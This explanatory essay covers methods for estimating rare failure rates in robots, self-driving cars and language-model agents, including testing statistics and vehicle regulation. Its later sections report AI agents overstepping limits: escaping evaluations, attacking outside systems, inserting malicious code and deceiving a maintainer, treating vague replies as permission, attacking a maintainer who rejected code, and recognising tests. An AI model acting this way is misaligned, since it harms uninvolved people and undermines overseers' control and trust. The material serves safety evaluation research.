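Zhao and colleagues adapt a 1998 model from software research to compare the two methods as ways of finding faults. In the model, the agent has a single fault, which makes it fail in a fraction q of ordinary trials. If any test trial reveals the fault, the developers repair it and the failure probability falls to zero; otherwise it stays at q. The expected risk after testing is therefore q times the chance that the tests miss the fault.

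With t random trials, the remaining risk is

q(1 − q)^t

For scenario testing, the tester divides the situations into n types and runs t/n trials of each. The fault lies entirely within one type, which makes up a share w of ordinary use. Trials of that type fail with probability q/w, and trials of the other types never fail. The remaining risk is then

q(1 − q/w)^(t/n)

The table gives the results for 1,000 trials, ten types of situation and a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 ordinary trials.

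| Faulty type's share of use | Failure rate within the type | Risk after scenario testing | Risk after random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.00003q | 0.37q |
| 10% | 1% | 0.37q | 0.37q |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.82q | 0.37q |

Scenario testing gives the faulty type 100 trials whether that type makes up 1% of use or half of it. Random testing gives it about ten trials in the first case and about 500 in the second. When the type makes up 1% of use, scenario testing almost never misses the fault. When it makes up half, scenario testing spends 900 trials on situations the agent can handle and misses the fault 82% of the time. The two methods are equally good when the faulty type's share of use equals its share of scenario testing's trials, which is one in ten here.

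Some faults can occur in many types of situation. A car's vision system might fail to recognise an object at a junction, on a motorway or in a car park. Scenario testing finds such a fault sooner only if the fault appears more often in the chosen trials than in ordinary ones. If dirt on the cameras causes the fault and the test team cleans them before every track run, ordinary driving will probably reveal it first.

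### How much depends on the assumptions?

The reversal in the table depends on dividing the trials equally. Dividing them by each type's share of use would give almost the same results as random testing. A tester who knows those shares would do better to divide half of the trials equally and half by share of use. If the fault is in a type that makes up 1% of use, the chance of missing it is then about 0.3%, which keeps nearly all of the benefit of equal division. For a type that makes up 50% of use, the chance falls from 82% with equal division to 55%.

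The model also assumes that the tester samples situations of the faulty type as they occur in use. A tester who can tell which examples of each type are hardest could find the fault sooner by picking those.

The model also makes the stronger assumption of perfect repair, in which developers remove the whole fault after one failed trial without creating a new one. A programmer may be able to do this by correcting a line of code, but retraining a neural network changes its behaviour in many situations at once. The reliability of DeepMind's humanoid rose and fell during training, and Gleave and colleagues' runner learned to cope with one adversary but then lost to the next one.

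If a repair removes only half of the fault, finding it reduces the risk by less. With the fault in the 1% type, scenario testing then leaves a risk of about 0.5q and random testing about 0.68q, a much smaller difference than in the table.

Retraining also makes earlier acceptance tests less useful, because they measured a different policy. If an agent succeeds in 900 random trials and fails the next one, a developer who retrains it can't count the 900 successes towards the new version's record.

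### Can a good predictor avoid the reversal?

A failure predictor doesn't divide the trials equally, so it might seem to escape the problem. The same model shows when it does. If the predictor sends a share s of the 1,000 trials to the faulty type, the chance of missing the fault is about

e^(−s/w)

Random testing gives s = w, so it misses the fault 37% of the time. The predictor does better only if it gives the faulty type a larger share of the trials than that type has in ordinary use.

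A perfect predictor sends every trial to the faulty type, so it almost never misses the fault, even if that type makes up only 1% of use. If the type makes up half of use, random testing has only a 14% chance of missing the fault. But a predictor that rates the faulty type as safe and never tests it always misses the fault. When faulty situations are common, a good predictor is therefore only slightly better than random testing, while a bad one can be much worse.

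Giving one type of situation a larger share of the trials leaves a smaller share for the others, so no way of choosing trials can beat random testing for every possible fault. A predictor helps only to the extent that it correctly identifies where the remaining faults are.

DeepMind's predictor was clearly right about many of the humanoid's failures. But Uesato and colleagues didn't retrain the agents on the failures they found, so their results don't show how much safer retraining would have made the agents.

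Their search also has some protection against focusing on faults that almost never matter, because it draws every batch of candidates from the operating distribution. A group of dangerous poses that makes up one ten-millionth of that distribution would appear in only about one in 1,000 batches of 10,000. INDAGO has less protection, because it creates new situations by altering old failures, even if those situations would rarely occur in use. Adaptive stress testing directly rewards its adversary for finding likely failures.

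### When the operating distribution is a guess

All of these comparisons assume that the tester knows how often each situation occurs. In practice, someone has to estimate these frequencies, and a wrong estimate can make the agent look better than it is.

DeepMind's humanoid, for example, started only from poses that another agent had reached in successful runs. This left out poses that occur on the way to a fall, and nobody knows how often a real robot would start from the remaining poses.

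The humanoids under test had learned partly from 1,000 demonstrations by the agent that supplied the poses. They may be less reliable in poses that this agent rarely or never reached, such as those after a person pushes them. The failure rate of one in 110,000 applies only to poses from those successful runs.

A wrong estimate of one group's share can change the result considerably. In the earlier example with two groups, hard situations made up 1% of use and the policy failed in 9% of them, which gave an overall failure probability of about 0.0010. If hard situations actually make up 3% of use, the probability is about 0.0028.

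A tester who recorded every initial condition can correct this mistake without new trials by recalculating the weights with the new shares. This works better after a guided test than after a random one. In the example, 1,000 trials chosen by the square-root rule include about 21 failures in hard situations, enough for a fair estimate of the failure rate in that group. Random testing would put about ten trials in that group, with a 39% chance that none of them would fail. Recalculation can't correct for situations that the test left out.

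Testing in ordinary operation doesn't require an estimate of how common each situation is. A car carrying passengers meets junctions, cyclists and heavy rain as often as they really occur. This is probably the best argument for testing in ordinary driving, but it doesn't apply to random trials in a simulator, where a programmer still has to decide how often it rains.

However, the miles represent only the places and seasons in which the cars drove, so testing in Phoenix reveals little about how they handle snow. Zhao and colleagues point out that the distribution of situations also changes over time as cities build new roads and start roadworks. Methods for tracking such changes exist for ordinary software, but they would need adapting to the much larger number of situations a car can meet.

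### What happens after the start

Setting only the initial condition leaves out everything that happens later in the trial, such as a gust of wind that topples the robot.

When later events cause most failures, choosing the start carefully saves few trials. Suppose a fraction u of all failures comes from causes that are equally likely from every start, such as a random push. If p is the overall failure probability, then the failure probability f*(x) is at least u·p for every start x. By the square-root rule, even the best choice of starts leaves a variance of roughly u·p or more, compared with roughly p for random testing. Guided testing can reduce the number of trials needed to estimate p by at most a factor of about 1/u. For example, if a third of falls come from random pushes, guided testing reduces the number of trials by at most a factor of about three.

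DeepMind's predictor cut the number of humanoid trials by a factor of 34, so at most about 3% of the humanoid's falls could have been of this kind. That seems plausible for a robot standing alone in a simulator. A robot working among people would be bumped more often, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

A tester can respond by including more details in the initial condition, x. Uesato and colleagues let the tester control simulator settings, so x could include the time and strength of a push. Fremont and colleagues did something similar on their test track, deciding in advance when the pedestrian would stop and for how long. But each added detail gives the predictor more to learn, and the training log is useful only if it includes that detail.

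Trials can also begin partway through a task. The humanoid's starting poses were snapshots from at least ten seconds into another agent's run, so they include some positions that a robot would reach only after standing for a while. An adversary can also act throughout the trial, as in the collision-avoidance tests and the Michigan traffic simulations, but this requires a simulator or virtual traffic. If the tester can do none of these, random trials work almost as well as selected ones, and they include the later events at their natural frequency.

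### How vehicle rules combine the tests

The first global rules for fully autonomous driving require both chosen tests and evidence from ordinary driving. A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum voted separately on two identical sets of rules, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One set falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual acceptance. The forum's officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027.

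NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that, under the 1998 agreement, each country still has to go through its own process before the rules become national law. A country that can't adopt them has to say why.

Manufacturers must test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring them after release. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. In March 2026, a Japanese delegate who co-chaired the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. The session record appears with the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents from the UN meetings.

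The manufacturer chooses most of the test situations but has to justify the choice. Regulators check that the manufacturer's analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions as part of an audit, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing tools, quotes the 1958 version of the rules as requiring "reasonable coverage" of the conditions the vehicle is designed for and their boundaries. The manufacturer must explain how it measures coverage and what level it aims for, and the simulated, track and road tests together must cover enough to support the safety case.

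Assessors can also run their own tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a proposed explanation of the rules, they can base these tests on the manufacturer's safety claims and choose situations within, at the edge of or outside the vehicle's intended conditions. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to succeed by testing only what its car does well. But a few extra tests can't measure how often rare failures happen.

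The European Union's existing rule for fully automated vehicles combines prescribed tests with evidence from the manufacturer. According to the rule's text on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer's documents must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios over its lifetime.

Coverage requirements address only part of Zhao and colleagues' criticism. They make a manufacturer consider situations it might have ignored, but high coverage doesn't show how often the vehicle will fail. To estimate that, the manufacturer also needs to know what share of driving each situation makes up and how often the vehicle fails in it. Monitoring after release provides better information about both.

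Waymo's published approach follows a similar order, with simulation and a safety argument before release and crash comparisons afterwards. The comparisons can reveal a fault that the earlier tests missed, or show that the estimate of how often hard situations occur was wrong.

Before release, a developer can use the two kinds of test in sequence. After a repair like the one that followed Liu and colleagues' tests of basic driving skills, the developer should measure the new version's crash rate with random trials, properly weighted guided trials, or both.

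## Does the same reasoning apply to language-model agents?

The argument for screening can also apply to agents without a body. A language-model agent is a program built around a model that generates text. The model reads a task, writes commands for a computer, reads the results and continues until it finishes or runs out of time. Developers now train these models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks. The parts of a test for such an agent match those of a robot test fairly well.

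| | Robot or car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition, x | pose, road or object position | the task, the tools and the state of the computer |
| Remaining randomness, Z | sensor noise, timing | chance in the choice of words, replies from people and websites |
| Failure | a fall or collision | harmful advice, or an action nobody authorised |
| Cheap screen | a predictor or physics simulator | a world simulated by another language model |
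| Costly trial | a run on the machine | a run that needs expert judgement or touches live systems |

Many tests of language models are cheap because a model can answer a short question in seconds, but long tasks can be slow and expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated company network for them to attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Someone also has to work out what happened in each run. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, to check that cheating has not inflated the results.

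### When a live trial reaches outsiders

A robot that falls during a test usually damages only itself, but an agent with internet access can harm people uninvolved in the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists several cases from 2026. Agents escaped an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations.

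Anthropic's testers did not mean to run live trials. According to Anthropic, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. To look for other cases, the company scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. However, a review that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

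AISI's *Incident Report* describes a live test in July 2026. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks and instructed them to solve a security challenge. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

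| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

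The runs showed that agents would act this way on the real internet without anyone asking them to, but they are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not say how they could use the internet. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions. Even the 44 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

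More runs would have given better figures, but each would have put outsiders at risk. A tester who looks for the worst situations is deliberately raising that risk, so a live search for failures is hard to justify, however few trials it needs.

### The same behaviour in a simulated world

AISI later studied the same kind of behaviour in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It ran the tests in Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate everything the agent encounters. The agent's commands never reached a real computer or person, so the tests put no one at risk. AISI ran them before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, again with the filters against misuse switched off.

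Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the test's scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

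A simulation lets testers repeat a dangerous scenario, compare models and change one instruction at a time. It can't show whether an attack would have worked on real computers, or how often the agent would attempt one there. GPT-5.6 Sol was included in both sets of tests, but its results can't be used to check the simulation because the July count covers any unsanctioned action, while the simulated figure covers only completed attacks.

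AISI also knew what to look for because it drew on the earlier incidents. This resembles replaying old failures from a robot's training log. AISI says that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

A sealed network of working computers is something in between, like a test track for a car. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran its company network disconnected from the internet. The network still lacked human defenders, cloud services and real users. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

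Set-up errors therefore affected this test, AISI's July runs and Anthropic's evaluations. A computer's state includes so many settings that testers can easily get x wrong and record a different trial from the one they ran.

### From the worst of a thousand queries to the worst of a million

A tester can calculate the exact probability that a language model will give a particular answer, even if it is one in a billion. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text at each step, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For that answer, the tester can calculate f*(x) instead of estimating it from trials.

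Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures from tests that contain none. They call f*(x) the elicitation probability of the query x. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the operating distribution.
2. Find the elicitation probability p of each query.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
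4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities. The theory allows three shapes for the upper end of a distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. If we write p as 10^(−z), this assumption means that z for the worst query shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third each time.

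| Number of queries | z for the worst query | Chance that the worst query causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that a million queries would probably include one that fails about once in 15 attempts.

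Queries that each look safe can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on Claude models from 2024, using queries that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. The Gumbel method also gave false reassurance less often, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

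They also gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. The forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where a misaligned answer was never the more likely one in the sample. Jones and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that questionnaire-style tests fall short for agents, which can carry out an action instead of describing it.

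The forecast can overlook a group of failures, just as a failure predictor can. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that nearly always causes a failure. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest scores contain no information about that kind of query.

The method would also be expensive for agents. The direct calculation covers only one exact answer, but an agent can do the same harm through many different series of commands. To count any answer with useful instructions, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least 100 answers to each query. Running each of 1,000 agent tasks 100 times, at $168 a run, would cost $16.8 million.

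They suggest saving money by giving up early on queries that are unlikely to be among the ten worst. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that applies a similar idea to ordinary evaluations by running more trials only where the results are still uncertain. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the tool removed 57% to 97% of the trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each. Stopping early would probably save less when forecasting rare failures, because a task with ten clean runs may still fail once in 100.

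### Searching for prompts and bounding the risk

A tester can search for queries that cause bad behaviour instead of sampling queries as they come. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* 2025 work in which it trained reinforcement learning agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in models such as Llama and Qwen. One prompt, written as if by a user in distress, led Qwen to recommend self-harm.

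When the behaviour is rare, nearly every prompt scores zero, the same problem that rules out the cross-entropy method for DeepMind's humanoid. Transluce instead samples answers from a separate proposal model, as described in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. This gives a smoother reward, which Transluce calls the propensity bound because it is also a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs.

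The basic form of such a bound takes only a few lines to derive. For a given prompt, let π(o) be the chance that the tested model gives the answer o, and let q(o) be the chance that the proposal model writes it. Suppose the proposal model writes only answers that show the behaviour. The ratio π(o)/q(o) then works like a weight in importance sampling:

chance of the behaviour ≥ average of π(o)/q(o), with o drawn from q

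The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

log(chance of the behaviour) ≥ average of [log π(o) − log q(o)]

Suppose only two answers show the behaviour, and the tested model gives them with chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The true chance of the behaviour is then about 1 in 990. A proposal model that writes each answer half the time gives a lower bound of 1 in 5,000, while one that always writes the likelier answer gives 1 in 1,000. Both bounds are valid, but the better proposal model's is closer to the true chance. The bound also gives every prompt a graded score, even if the tested model would almost never show the behaviour in ordinary sampling.

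A lower bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. It also applies to the prompts that the search produces, which users may rarely write. Jones and colleagues likewise argue that searches in general can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and miss others by looking at the wrong kind of input. Their own forecasts rely on a representative sample instead, and they suggest weighing the two kinds of evidence together.

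AISI researchers followed this work in 2026 with a study of what makes the behaviour more likely. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, in *Propensity Inference*, measured how 12 features of an agent's environment affect unsanctioned behaviour. They used Bayesian generalised linear models, which for pass-or-fail results usually take the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + effect of feature 1 + effect of feature 2 + …

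The odds of failure are p/(1 − p). If a model fails 1% of the time and each of two features triples the odds, it fails 2.9% of the time with one feature and 8.3% with both. A tester can therefore measure the features' effects in situations where failures are common and use them to predict the failure rate where failures are rare, as long as the effects combine in the same way in both.

Järviniemi and colleagues also guard against circular analysis, or using the same runs both to pick out a suspicious feature and to measure its effect. Reusing the runs this way would let luck exaggerate the effect, as it does when a tester picks the best of 50 humanoids.

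One feature of a scenario can have a large effect on the failure rate. Scale AI reports that on *PropensityBench*, a set of 5,874 scenarios with simulated dangerous tools, models on average chose a harmful option 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% under pressure, almost a fourfold increase in the odds. A tester who left pressure out of the scenarios would get a very misleading failure rate.

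### Where the analogy is weakest

Nobody knows the operating distribution for a general-purpose agent. The simulated humanoid's initial condition was only a starting pose, but an agent's includes the wording of the task, the files on the computer and the contents of any website it might visit. Developers can learn from logs and small trial releases, and AISI has studied 177,000 tools to find out what people use agents for. But users find new tasks as models improve, and attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and the queries in their main tests came from another language model rather than users.

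A tester can still search for failures without knowing the operating distribution, because one failure in a plausible situation is worth fixing. But without it, they can't turn the results into a reliable failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic describes a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Nobody can say how often this happens without knowing how many similar rejections led to no attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

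DeepMind's predictors learned from weaker agents that failed more often than the final one. In AISI's simulations, the more capable model failed more often. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, so a predictor trained on GPT-5.5's runs would have had no examples of this failure. A more capable model can carry out plans that its predecessors could not. Versions of Astra from earlier in its training might provide better data, but AISI's comparison doesn't test that.

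The effect of a situation can also vary between models. In *PropensityBench*, pressure raised the rate of harmful choices by Qwen 3 8B, a small model, from 57.8% to 75.2%, roughly doubling the odds. Across all the models tested, the odds nearly quadrupled. The much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% under pressure, slightly above Qwen.

Judges may also disagree about whether an agent failed. A humanoid's fall is easy to define, but people could reasonably disagree about whether telling an agent to use its best judgement permitted a borderline action. Bloom, an automatic testing tool from Anthropic, counts a run as showing a behaviour if it scores at least 7 out of 10, so a judge who is one point stricter would report a different rate. Even small error rates matter when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 and the agent really fails once in 100,000, there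 will be about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Experts can recheck the flagged runs, but that won't catch failures the judge missed.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which AISI calls the main limitation of its Astra simulations. AISI reports that in an April 2026 experiment, an agent inside one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name despite countermeasures.
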